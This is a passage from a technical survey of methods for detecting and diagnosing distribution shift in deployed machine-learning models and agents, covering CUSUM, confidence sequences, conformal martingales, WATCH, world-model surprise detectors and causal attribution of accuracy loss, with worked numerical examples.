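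Gradual drift is harder for both CUSUM and ADWIN to detect. Suppose the error rate climbs evenly from 5% to 15% over 1,000 cases. The CUSUM score above doesn't rise on average until the error rate passes 9.2%, about 420 cases in, and its expected value reaches ln(1,000) only after about 760 cases. By then the model has made about 29 more errors than it would have made at the old rate, compared with 10 after a sudden jump. In ADWIN, the newer part of the window mixes slightly changed results with more changed ones, so the averages of the older and newer parts differ by less than the full change. A monitor that keeps adding recent data to its reference sample is even more likely to miss the drift, because a slow enough drift shifts the reference too.

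### Confidence sequences on the error rate

Lorden's guarantee concerns the average time to a false alarm, and a CUSUM that runs long enough will certainly raise one. A stronger guarantee, which statisticians call anytime-valid, limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, no matter how often or for how long the operators check.

Podkopaev and Ramdas get this guarantee from confidence sequences. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every observation, and with probability at least 95% all of the intervals contain the true value. They compared the two on simulated streams of up to 1,000 observations, using lower bounds that should fail at most 10% of the time. The ordinary bound met this limit when they computed it once per stream, but its failure rate soon exceeded 10% when they kept recomputing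 the bound as observations arrived. The confidence sequence stayed within the limit in both cases.

Their monitor uses the deployed model's risk, meaning its expected loss, which is simply the error rate if each error costs 1. Before deployment, it computes an upper confidence bound on the risk from labelled examples. After deployment, it updates a lower confidence bound as labels arrive, and raises an alarm when

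lower bound on current risk > upper bound on original risk + tolerance

If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. In one simulation with 1,000 original examples, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured error, so with a tolerance of five points, the lower bound on current error had to be about 7.5 points above the original measurement to raise an alarm. This slows detection but also prevents alarms over harmless shifts. With a digit classifier and a tolerance of ten points, moving the digits sideways or up and down was the only visible corruption that consistently caused alarms. With photographs of objects and a model that returns a set of possible labels, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently caused them.

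The data may also keep drifting after deployment, provided the monitor tracks the average risk since deployment, as Zhang and colleagues' monitor does. However, this average responds slowly to a late change. If a model has an error rate of 5% for 10,000 cases and 15% afterwards, the average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe avoiding this delay by starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any test does. The guarantee is then the weaker kind, a lower bound on the average time to a false alarm. If each test has false-alarm probability δ, the bound is 1/δ, which is only 20 cases for δ = 5%, so each test needs a much smaller δ.

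### Betting that something has changed

Another way to get an anytime-valid guarantee is to treat monitoring as gambling. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that something has changed, at odds that would be fair if nothing had. If nothing has changed, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c, by an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

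The likelihood ratio in CUSUM is already such a bet. It multiplies the gambler's wealth by 3 after an error and by 0.895 after a correct prediction, and at a 5% error rate these average to 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 ≈ 1. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) uses a bet of this form to decide whether a proposed correction predicts better than the original model. But a bet of this form requires two fully specified models.

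Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, avoid that requirement by betting on ranks. ("Martingale" is the mathematical term for wealth in a fair game.) Each case gets a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's error. The conformal p-value of a new case is roughly the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as large. If the new score is the 20th largest of 500, the p-value is about 0.04. When the data come from one unchanging distribution, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects larger errors can bet on small p-values by multiplying the wealth by

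h(p) = 1 − (p − 0.5)

Suppose the next five p-values are 0.04, 0.10, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.08. The bets multiply the wealth by 1.46, 1.40, 1.48, 1.20 and 1.42, bringing it to about 5.2. Each bet can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, so it takes at least 12 cases to reach an alarm threshold of 100. In practice, the gambler splits the wealth among several bets and shifts it towards those that have been winning.

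When each case is ranked against everything seen so far, cases from after a change gradually enter the comparison and make later ones look normal. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a label shift in which the share of one class rose from 25% to 75%, enough to lower accuracy by more than ten points. The martingales missed the shift when it was present from the start, because they had no unshifted cases to compare it with. When 100 unshifted cases came first, they detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs. They consistently detected a drift that came in large steps, but they responded weakly to slow drifts, and about equally to a harmless one and a harmful one. These experiments used a simple betting strategy. A better one may detect more, but cases from after the change would still enter the comparison.

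Comparing new cases with a fixed reference sample removes the contamination. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, found that an existing method of this kind still reacted slowly to late shifts. Its median delay grew roughly ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 unchanged cases. One reason is that a fixed reference sample only approximates the true distribution, so the method applies a small penalty to every bet. A gambler who bets steadily therefore loses money before the shift and has to win it back afterwards. Their solution is to divide the initial wealth among many gamblers, each of whom holds a share in cash until a different starting time, so that one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing.

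On synthetic data and corrupted photographs, their delay hardly depended on when the shift occurred, and after 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged cases they detected shifts two to five times faster than the earlier methods. Their delay still grows with ln(t₀), where t₀ is the number of cases before the change, and Liu and colleagues prove that no procedure can avoid this growth under anytime-valid control. The delay grows because the gamblers' shares must add up to 1, so those who start late get very little. In the error-rate example, a change after 10,000 cases would add roughly 130 cases to the delay. By comparison, the delay bound in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) includes a term that grows with the square root of the stable period.

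A team that can investigate an occasional false alarm loses little by accepting one every 10,000 cases on average. In return, its detection delay doesn't grow as the deployment ages. The anytime-valid guarantee makes more sense if an alarm triggers something disruptive, such as withdrawing the model.

### WATCH: adapting to mild shifts and naming the cause

An ordinary conformal martingale accumulates evidence of any change in the data, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor that allows for covariate shift, so it accumulates evidence only when a shift in the inputs can't explain the new errors.

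It runs two martingales side by side. One looks only at the inputs, and scores each by its distance from its nearest neighbours. The main one looks at the model's errors, so it needs labels, and late labels add directly to its delay. Both begin as ordinary conformal martingales. When the input martingale passes a set threshold, WATCH starts training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. From the classifier it estimates the density ratio w(x), which is how much more common an input x is now than before. The main martingale then uses this ratio to weight the old cases when it computes p-values:

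p = Σ wᵢ · 1{scoreᵢ > score of the new case}, plus a random share of the weight of any ties

where the weights add up to 1 and the sum includes the new case.

For example, suppose 10% of a clinic's patients used to be elderly and now half are. The model still makes a large error for 5% of younger patients and 25% of elderly ones, but the change in mix raises the overall share of patients with a large error from 7% to 15%. An unweighted martingale would treat this increase as evidence of a change. The weights count each old elderly patient five times and each younger one about 0.56 times, which raises the expected share to 15%, matching the new rate. WATCH also uses these weights to adjust the ranges it reports around the model's predictions, so it adapts to the shift as well as tolerating it. This can't work if the new patients are older than anyone in the old data, because there is nobody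 to give more weight to. The main martingale should then raise an alarm.

The combination of the two martingales suggests a cause:

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, handled by reweighting |
| High | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
| Low | Alarm | Concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues tested the first row on medical-expenditure records by shifting the patients towards younger and better-educated people after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The shift was harmless, because the reported ranges still contained the true value at least the intended 90% of the time. On average over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. On corrupted images, WATCH cut unnecessary alarms to about a third (7.3 against 25.4 on digits, and 12.2 against 34.3 on lightly corrupted photographs), but missed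 slightly more real shifts (2.9 against 2.4, and 6.6 against 5.9). It isn't always clear whether WATCH has tolerated a shift or missed it. In one demonstration it raised no alarm at medium brightness corruption, which the researchers present as adaptation, though elsewhere they count medium corruption as harmful.

They also simulated concept shifts by altering the outcomes in three datasets, and compared WATCH with the tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The table gives the average detection delay, measured in cases, first with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and then with an average of 20,000 cases before a false alarm.

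| Dataset | WATCH, 1% ever | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% ever | WATCH, 20,000 cases | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductivity | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is three to five times faster under the stricter guarantee. Under the weaker one, it is clearly faster only on the superconductivity data, and the methods tie on bike sharing. Ordinary conformal martingales were as fast as WATCH throughout, so WATCH's weighting does not change how quickly it detects concept shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method tests whether the risk has risen, while a conformal martingale can react to any change in the pattern of errors, including an improvement.

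There is less evidence for the diagnoses. Prinster and colleagues show that, averaged over 200 runs, the two martingales behave as the rule predicts in one example each of mild covariate shift, extreme covariate shift and concept shift. They don't report how often the rule identifies the right cause in a single run, which is what an operator would see, and they don't test two shifts at once. If a clinic took on older patients in the same month as it adopted a new diagnostic guideline, both martingales could rise, and the rule would attribute the rise to the change in patients. A label shift, such as one caused by flu season, could lead to the same error. A poor density-ratio estimate can also cause an alarm. In one synthetic example, WATCH raised an alarm when it estimated the ratio by logistic regression but adapted without an alarm when it used a small neural network.

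The false-alarm guarantee also has a gap. The first four versions of the paper claimed that the weighted p-values are independent for any distribution, which the fifth version disproves with a three-observation counterexample. The corrected theorem covers the covariate shifts that WATCH is meant to tolerate. But once the working version starts adapting, it saves computation by comparing every new case with the same set of old ones, which makes the p-values depend on each other. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then also requires the old scores to match their true distribution exactly, which a finite sample can only approximate.

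## Detecting change when an agent's predictions fail

The monitors described so far receive data and look for changes in it. An agent that acts can also predict the result of each action and compare the prediction with what happens. For instance, when it turns the right key in a lock, it predicts that the door will unlock. If the door stays locked, that one observation is evidence of a change, whereas a two-sample test would need a batch of observations.

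This comparison needs no labels, since the next observation shows whether the prediction was right. It also allows for the agent's own movements. When a robot drives into another room, its camera images change abruptly, and a test on the images alone could raise an alarm even though nothing in the building has changed. A prediction that takes the robot's last action into account already includes the new room.

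The predictions come from a world model, which computes the next state of the environment from the current state and the action. Some world models are neural networks and others are lists of readable rules. Detectors also differ in how large or how frequent prediction errors must be to trigger an alarm.

### Surprise in a learned world model

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built a detector on DreamerV2, a reinforcement-learning agent that learns a neural world model and then trains its policy, the part that chooses actions, on experience simulated by that model. At each step, the model has a summary h of what the agent has observed and done, and a new image x. It represents the current situation as a compact code z and computes two probability distributions over z. The first, p(z|h), predicts z from h alone, and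 the second, p(z|h, x), also uses the image.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between these two distributions measures how far the prediction was off, and researchers call it surprise. Training reduces it, so in a familiar environment it stays low. A simple detector would raise an alarm whenever surprise exceeded a fixed number. But to choose that number, someone needs an idea of how much surprise an unknown change will cause, and the whole problem is that nobody can foresee the change. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead compute a new limit at every step by giving the model an empty history, h₀. They treat an observation as normal if

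KL[p(z|h, x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h, x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h, x) ‖ p(z|h₀, x)]

Each term compares the model's best-informed distribution with a guess based on less information. The left side is the error of a guess from the history alone. The right side, which sets the limit, is the error of a guess made with neither the history nor the image, minus the error of a guess from the image alone. The limit is thus how much the image alone improves the guess.

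Suppose the guess from nothing is off by 12 nats and the guess from the image alone is off by 4, so the limit is the difference, 8. In a familiar corridor, the history predicts the next image well, and surprise is perhaps 0.5. If a door then vanishes, the history becomes misleading and surprise jumps to 9. The model also interprets the unfamiliar image poorly, so the guess from the image alone is off by 7 and the limit drops to 5. The detector raises an alarm because surprise exceeds the limit. If the guess from the image alone is worse than the guess from nothing, the limit is negative, and the detector always raises an alarm because surprise is a KL divergence and can't be negative.

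The inequality has no number for a user to set, but it can raise false alarms. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that KL divergences don't add up like ordinary distances, so the inequality can fail when nothing has changed. They define novelty as a permanent change, but a single failure counts as a detection, so a momentary camera glitch could also set off an alarm.

The researchers trained agents in ordinary versions of a grid puzzle with keys and doors (MiniGrid), four Atari games and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. They then ran the same policies in altered versions and compared the KL bound with two other detectors. RIQN uses an ensemble of five networks to predict each feature of the next observation, and applies CUSUM to the errors. PP-Mare uses the same world model as the KL bound but compares two reconstructed images, one from before the model receives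 the real image and one from after. Both of these detectors need thresholds, which the researchers tuned for each environment. The table gives some of the average delays, in steps.

| Change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | under 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Kangaroo: the agent jumps to another floor | 9.9 | 85.2 | 166.3 |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 |
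| Walker: much higher friction | 5.9 | 2.0 | 13.6 |
| Cart-pole: stronger damping | 25.0 | 94.5 | 1.7 |
| Quadruped: stronger damping | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 |

The KL bound had a false-positive rate of at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's rate was 52% on the grid puzzle, between 17% and 43% on the Atari games, and up to 68% on the cart-pole. These frequent false alarms are probably the main reason for RIQN's very short delay in the cart-pole row, because its scores there separated changed from unchanged conditions hardly better than chance (an area under the ROC curve of 0.52). However, RIQN also detected mild image noise faster than the KL bound on all four simulated bodies, and in those tests its scores separated the conditions well.

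PP-Mare detected several physical changes sooner than the KL bound, so avoiding a tuned threshold can delay detection. The KL bound did worst on the quadruped with stronger damping, where its scores were no better than chance. Its 1% false-positive rate is hard to interpret because Zollicoffer and colleagues do not state whether it is per step or per episode. A per-step rate of 1% would wrongly stop an agent about once every hundred steps.

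### Rules that fail repeatedly

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduced WorldCloner, which replaces the neural world model with rules. Each rule consists of a range of states, an action and an effect. One rule might be that if the agent has the yellow key, is in front of the locked door and performs "unlock", the door becomes unlocked.

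The system learns its rules from experience. After every action, it looks for a rule with the same action and effect. If it finds one whose range is too narrow, it widens the range to include the new case. If a rule applies but predicted the wrong effect, as when the agent tries to move forward and hits a wall, the system splits the rule's range around the exception and adds a rule for that exception. If nothing matches, it writes a new rule for exactly that state. In an empty grid, the system's predictions were almost perfect after about 2,000 steps.

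Once the policy and the rules are good enough, learning stops and monitoring begins. WorldCloner detects a novelty in either of two cases:

- the same rule fails n times in a row
- the same state defeats prediction on more than n consecutive visits

Balloch and colleagues set n = 2. Unlike the KL bound, requiring repetition filters out many one-off failures. The condition on states helps detect local changes. If one floor tile became slippery, the rule for moving forward would still work on every other tile and might never fail twice in a row, but the prediction for that tile would fail on every visit.

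In one experiment, the yellow key stopped opening the door and a blue key opened it instead. After detecting the failure, WorldCloner resumes learning and removes the old rule. But its policy is a neural network that still directs the agent to the yellow key. To retrain the policy with fewer real attempts, WorldCloner simulates runs with the corrected rules and trains on a mix of 40% simulated and 60% real experience. With a larger simulated share, the agent did not fully recover.

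The table gives the real steps needed to get within 5% of final performance, averaged over three runs. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with no world model, and WorldCloner uses it to train its policy.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes safe, opening a shortcut | 139,000 | never adapted | 83,000 |
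| Lava becomes deadly, closing a shortcut | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner needed 40% to 56% fewer steps than PPO to adapt. DreamerV2 adapted to the new key in about half as many steps as WorldCloner, but it made over 200 times as many updates to its policy. Results varied a lot between runs. PPO and DreamerV2 had no detector and kept learning throughout, so the comparison covers WorldCloner as a whole and doesn't isolate the benefit of detecting the change. WorldCloner can correct a rule after a single observation, yet it took nearly a million steps to recover with the new key, so almost all of the delay came from retraining the policy.

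### When a plan goes wrong

A planning agent has a description of each action, listing its preconditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. If it corrects a description, it can make a new plan immediately, with no neural policy to retrain. Researchers at Tufts University built two such agents for the Minecraft-like pogo-stick task.

Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021) describe the earlier agent in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*. After every action, it updates its knowledge base with the predicted effects, then observes the world and looks for differences. In one test, a fence appeared around the crafting table just as the agent obtained its last ingredient. The knowledge base listed air at those locations, so the agent detected a contradiction. It also had no record of a material called "fence", but it inferred that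 it could break the fence from a general rule that materials are breakable unless marked otherwise. It then made a new plan that went through the fence.

An outside team tested this agent on 180 scenarios that the developers had not seen. The agent detected 84.5% of the novelties and raised no false alarms. It detected 90% to 100% of new kinds of object but only 64% to 68% of changes to the properties of familiar ones. One change it missed was a new material in the boundary walls. Its knowledge base contained nothing about what the walls were made of, so the new material did not violate any expectation. The task completion rate is unclear because the overall average is 56%, but the averages for the separate groups of scenarios all lie between 76% and 91%.

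In the later architecture, by Goel and colleagues, the way a plan goes wrong decides how the agent searches for the cause.

- If the planner finds no plan at all, the agent explores places it hasn't observed and interacts with other characters.
- If a precondition that should hold does not, the agent corrects its record of the world and replans.
- If an action has only some of its predicted effects, the agent rewrites the description of that action and replans.
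- If an action has no effect, the agent can repeat it in case the failure was accidental. It can also test extra preconditions, such as holding a tool, or try other actions on the same object. As a last resort, it uses reinforcement learning to find a new way of producing the missing effect.

These searches can miss the action the agent needs. In one scenario, the agent could no longer collect rubber from a tree tap in the usual way and had to break the tap. To save time, the developers had limited the search for alternatives to actions with one parameter. Breaking the tap required two, so the agent usually gave up. It succeeded only in the rare cases when a rival chopped down the tree first, because the agent then broke the tap to move it and unexpectedly received the rubber.

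Goel and colleagues tested the architecture on 288 novelties. The developers knew 216 of them, and another team concealed the other 72. Each novelty appeared in three tournaments of 50 games, starting after 5 to 20 normal games. A detection was correct if the agent reported a novelty after the change and not before. The basic agent, which had no learned components, was correct in 83.3% of tournaments and raised a false alarm before the change in 3.2%. It completed the task in 64.4% of the games after the change.

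These results combine the known and concealed novelties, so they don't show how well the agent handled changes its developers had never seen. The earlier tests, with all 180 scenarios hidden, are better evidence of that. Goel and colleagues report separate figures for the known and concealed sets for an optional component that detects unfamiliar images. In the concealed set, it flagged 85% of changed games, but also 30% of normal ones. With the same threshold, it had flagged 19% of normal games in the known set.

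How well the basic agent detected a change was also a poor guide to how well it coped. For changed relations, such as traders appearing in different parts of the arena, its detection was correct in 96% of tournaments, but it finished the task in only 48% of games. For changes in how other characters act, its detection was correct in 61% of tournaments, and it finished the task in 94% of games. Some changes hardly needed to be detected. When the rival started mining diamonds first, the basic agent didn't notice, but its planner happened to put diamonds first too.

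### Randomness and poor models

A failed prediction is weaker evidence of change in a world that is partly random. Suppose a sticky lock fails on 30% of attempts. Any given pair of consecutive attempts then has a 9% chance of both failing, so a detector with n = 2 would often raise an alarm over an ordinary lock. With n = 5 the chance falls to about 0.24%, but the agent would have to fail five times before detecting a real change. This is the usual trade-off between delay and false alarms. WorldCloner's rules can store several possible effects with their probabilities, but Balloch and colleagues tested WorldCloner only in deterministic grids.

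Goel and colleagues had this problem with another optional component, a neural network that learns how other characters normally behave. Small random effects, such as where a broken block lands, could trigger a false alarm. This happened in only 3 of 150 unchanged games, but it affected two of the three tournaments because each had 50 games in which a false alarm could occur.

The size of a prediction error doesn't show whether it comes from chance or from a change. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), a paper on rewarding agents for exploring, points out that raw prediction error can't distinguish events a model could learn to predict from events it never could. It also discusses rewards based on how much the error falls after training. A detector could borrow this idea, because training on new data should reduce errors caused by a lasting change but not those caused by chance. The test would take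 time, and the agent would have to either stop or keep operating while it ran.

A poor model also causes surprise. Early in training, the KL bound flags every observation as novel, and a trained model can still be poor in places the agent never visited. Zollicoffer and colleagues showed this in a grid where they disabled the goal. In training, the agent had always travelled from left to right and had no reason to look at the back of the door, so the detector often reacted to unfamiliar views of the door. It identified contact with the false goal with 49% accuracy, which rose to 91% after they trained an agent from both sides of the map. A team preparing an agent for deployment could train the world model on more varied behaviour than the final policy needs.

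An agent can trigger its own novelty detector. When Goel and colleagues combined the behaviour model with the reinforcement learner, the agent had the best detection rate (88.7%) but completed the fewest tasks (61.9%). According to them, the learner's exploration altered the environment, other characters responded differently, and the behaviour model flagged their responses as novel. The agent then spent more time exploring.

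### Changes outside the agent's path

An agent only tests predictions about what it does and observes. When the lava in WorldCloner's maze became safe, the old route around it still worked, and every prediction along that route remained correct. Both WorldCloner and PPO took more than 25,000 steps to react, and only because small random variations in their behaviour eventually led them onto the lava. DreamerV2 had not found the shortcut across the lava after 2.5 million steps. It trained its policy entirely on its world model's predictions, and the model still predicted that lava was deadly, so the agent avoided it.

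Agents cannot detect some changes by observation alone. In one of Goel and colleagues' scenarios, the rival behaved normally unless the agent approached it; when the agent did, the rival offered to trade. The behaviour model never detected this change because it relied on passive observation.

Published detection delays usually leave out the time before the agent encounters a change. For the broken door, Zollicoffer and colleagues start counting when the agent tries to open it. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but an operator who wants to know how long a change might go unnoticed has to add the time until the agent next tries the door. Deliberate exploration would shorten that time but interfere with the task, so Goel and colleagues let their agent explore only for a limited period before it starts work.

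### Waiting for the reward to fall

Monitoring the agent's reward seems simpler and measures what operators care about, but reward often comes late. In the key-and-door puzzle, the agent receives it only at the goal, whereas the prediction fails as soon as the key does not work. Zollicoffer and colleagues exclude reward-based methods for this reason, and add that in a high-stakes environment it may be too late to recover by the time the reward falls.

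*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) monitors both signals. The robots use DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, to predict observations and rewards 15 steps ahead. The system averages the observation errors over all measured variables and tracks the reward error separately. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the system starts retraining the world model and the policy.

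When a controller trained in simulation was moved to a real one-tenth-scale model car, the observation error surged immediately. The reward dropped soon after, as the car drove jerkily and crashed. Its driving stabilised after about eight minutes of retraining, although the reward took around 40,000 steps to return to its level in simulation.

They then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error hardly changed. The error for one variable, the car's rate of turning, had a clear peak, but averaging over all variables hid it. Monitoring each variable separately would have revealed the peak, but would also have created more chances for false alarms.

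## Finding the cause of a data shift

When the model car lost grip, the error in its rate of turning gave a clue to what had changed, but monitors on predictive models often detect a shift without indicating its cause. A two-sample test on a clinic's records might raise an alarm because the patients are older, flu is spreading or new thermometers read too high, and each of these needs a different response.

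The word "cause" can also mean the factor of the distribution that changed, such as P(X) or P(Y|X), a particular variable, the step in the data pipeline that altered it, or whichever change accounts for the model's lost accuracy. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. It works for patients in general but is much less accurate for those with heart failure. If the team learns only that P(X) is responsible, it will probably retrain the model on reweighted data. If it learns that a few diagnosis codes account for most of the lost accuracy, it can investigate why those codes differ. Retraining makes sense if heart-failure patients really have those illnesses more often, but if staff record the diagnoses differently, the hospital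 may do better to change its recording practices.

### Dividing a loss between two changes

Suppose a model's only input is whether a patient belongs to group A or group B. The model is right for 95% of group A and 80% of group B, and 80% of patients are in group A. Later, the patients are split evenly between the groups, and accuracy on group B has fallen to 70%. Overall accuracy has dropped by 9.5 points, from 92% to 82.5%. Both the mix of patients, P(X), and the relation between group and outcome, P(Y|X), have changed. To divide the loss between them, one can calculate what accuracy would have been if only one of them had changed.

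| | Old relation (80% on B) | New relation (70% on B) |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix (80/20) | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| New mix (50/50) | 87.5% | 82.5% |

Changing the mix first lowers accuracy to 87.5%, which attributes 4.5 points of the drop to the mix and the remaining 5.0 to the relation. Changing the relation first lowers accuracy to 90%, which attributes 2.0 points to the relation and 7.5 to the mix.

The order matters because the two changes interact. The new mix raises group B's share of patients by 30 percentage points, and the new relation lowers accuracy on these additional patients by ten points, which reduces overall accuracy by 3.0 points. Neither change alone would have caused this loss, and each calculation attributes all of it to whichever change comes second.

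The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game. It averages each change's contribution over every possible order of the changes. Here it attributes (4.5 + 7.5)/2 = 6.0 points to the mix and (5.0 + 2.0)/2 = 3.5 to the relation, splitting equally the 3.0 points that depend on the order.

This is a convention for dividing the loss between the two causes, and it doesn't predict how much a repair would recover. Restoring accuracy on group B to 80% today, with the new mix in place, would gain 5.0 points rather than 3.5, and restoring the old mix would gain 7.5 rather than 6.0. The two gains add up to more than the total loss because either repair would recover the same 3.0 points.

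### Attribution with a causal graph

A change in one variable shows up in others that depend on it. If a clinic's patients become older, their blood pressure and medication will change too, even if age affects both as before. Comparing one variable at a time would flag all three.

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, avoid this by starting from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The graph splits the joint distribution into one mechanism per variable, namely its distribution given its direct causes:

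P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xⱼ | direct causes of Xⱼ)

In the clinic, only the mechanism for age has changed. To explain a change in a target such as average blood pressure, the method estimates every mechanism from the old data and again from the new data. It then swaps in the new mechanisms one at a time, records how much each swap changes the target, and averages each mechanism's effect over all possible swap orders. The two estimates of an unchanged mechanism will differ by chance, so the method could still attribute part of the change to it. To prevent this, the researchers first test whether a variable still differs between the samples once its direct causes are held fixed. If it doesn't, they pool the samples and attribute none of the change to that variable's mechanism.

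Budhathoki and colleagues tried the method on 30,718 US census records from 1994, asking why men were more likely than women to earn over $50,000. The calculation is the same for two groups as for two periods. Their graph had arrows from education to occupation and from both to income. Almost all of the difference came from occupation given education, meaning that men and women with the same level of education had different jobs. An algorithm suggested which variables were connected, but the researchers used their own knowledge to choose the arrows' directions. The method would have attributed any influence from outside the graph, such as working hours, to one of the graph's three mechanisms. The researchers acknowledge that data alone may not identify the graph, and that the Shapley values are then not identifiable either.

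Their method explains a change in the data, which may not harm a model. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea to the model's loss. They reweight the old labelled cases to imitate each combination of old and new mechanisms, then calculate the loss for each. Suppose the outcome is always twice the input plus some noise, and the model has learned exactly this. If the average input rises, the mechanism for the input has changed, but the method assigns it no blame because the model's errors are no larger.

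In one case study, researchers trained a model to predict deaths among intensive-care patients in the Midwestern United States, then tested it on 250 patients in the South. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to age. The researchers then added more older Midwestern patients to the training data and retrained the model, which reduced the gap in error between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the merged data or on the few Southern patients alone. The result is encouraging evidence that a diagnosis can improve a repair, although the researchers had made the age problem worse by removing older patients from the original training data.

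The method requires a correct graph with every variable observed, labels from both places, and old data that cover the new cases. The graph can also be hard to justify. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the Camelyon17 tissue slides, it attributed most of the accuracy lost between hospitals to differences in the images and little to the relation between image and label. They had drawn the arrow from image to label because pathologists assign the labels by looking at the images. If they had drawn it from disease to image, the method would have divided the loss between different mechanisms. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, a 2026 paper, still describes the method of Budhathoki and colleagues as conditional on a correctly assumed causal graph.

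Averaging over every order also takes a lot of computation. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares this Shapley average with a single fixed order in which causes change before their effects. With K = 10, the fixed order requires estimates for 10 combinations of mechanisms and the Shapley average requires 2,048. In the example with two groups, the fixed order would change the mix first and attribute 4.5 points to it. A fixed order takes less computation and has a clear causal meaning, but it ignores how a mechanism's effect depends on which others have already changed.

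### Comparing the relation where the samples overlap

Teams without a causal graph can still divide a drop in performance between changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses the example of a model that predicts employment from demographic data. The model is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Measuring how much the relation between demographics and employment changed requires comparing the model's errors on similar people in both states, which is possible only for kinds of people who live in both.

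The researchers therefore construct a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both samples. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of input x, its weight in S is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). In practice, a classifier that tries to tell the two samples apart supplies the weights. Write R_old(x) and R_new(x) for the model's average loss on input x before and after the change. The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

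- average R_old over S, minus average R_old over the old inputs (familiar but harder cases have become more common)
- average of R_new − R_old over S (the relation has changed)
- average R_new over the new inputs, minus average R_new over S (the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before)

In the example with two groups, S puts about 68% of its weight on group A and 32% on group B. The three terms are 1.76, 3.17 and 4.57 points. The second is due to the changed relation, and the first and third add up to 6.33 points for the changed mix. Each method so far calculates the changed relation's part by multiplying a share of patients for group B by the ten-point fall in accuracy. That share is 20% if the relation changes first, 50% if the mix changes first, 35% for the Shapley average and 32% for S. The differences are modest here, and Cai and colleagues report that their practical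 conclusions also depended little on their choice of shared distribution.

The method needs labels from both samples, but only enough from Maryland to evaluate the model, not to train a new one. It also can't separate the two causes where the samples don't overlap. If some Maryland residents are unlike anyone in West Virginia, the model may fail on them because they are unfamiliar or because their demographics relate to employment differently. Cai and colleagues count all of this loss as a shift in the inputs.

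Feng and colleagues go further and score individual variables without a full causal graph. They first divide the loss in accuracy among baseline variables such as age, other inputs such as diagnosis codes, and the relation between inputs and outcome. Within each of the last two, they score a variable by how well a change in it alone would explain which kinds of patients the model became less accurate for. The method also gives confidence intervals, which are important when there are few new labels. The researchers still have to assume that the variable being scored influences the remaining inputs and not the reverse.

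### Different causes, same inputs

All the methods that explain a loss of accuracy use recent labels, because different causes can produce exactly the same inputs. In the clinic's flu season, the share of patients with a fever rose from 13.5% to 24%. The table compares the flu season with two other causes of the same rise, for a model that predicts flu whenever the clinic records a fever.

| Situation | Recorded fevers | Patients with flu | Flu among recorded fevers | Model accuracy |
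|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13.5% | 5% | 30% | 89.5% |
| Flu season (label shift) | 24% | 20% | 67% | 88.0% |
| Nearby clinic sends its feverish patients (covariate shift) | 24% | 8% | 30% | 82.2% |
| Some thermometers read too high (data fault) | 24% | 5% | 17% | 79.2% |

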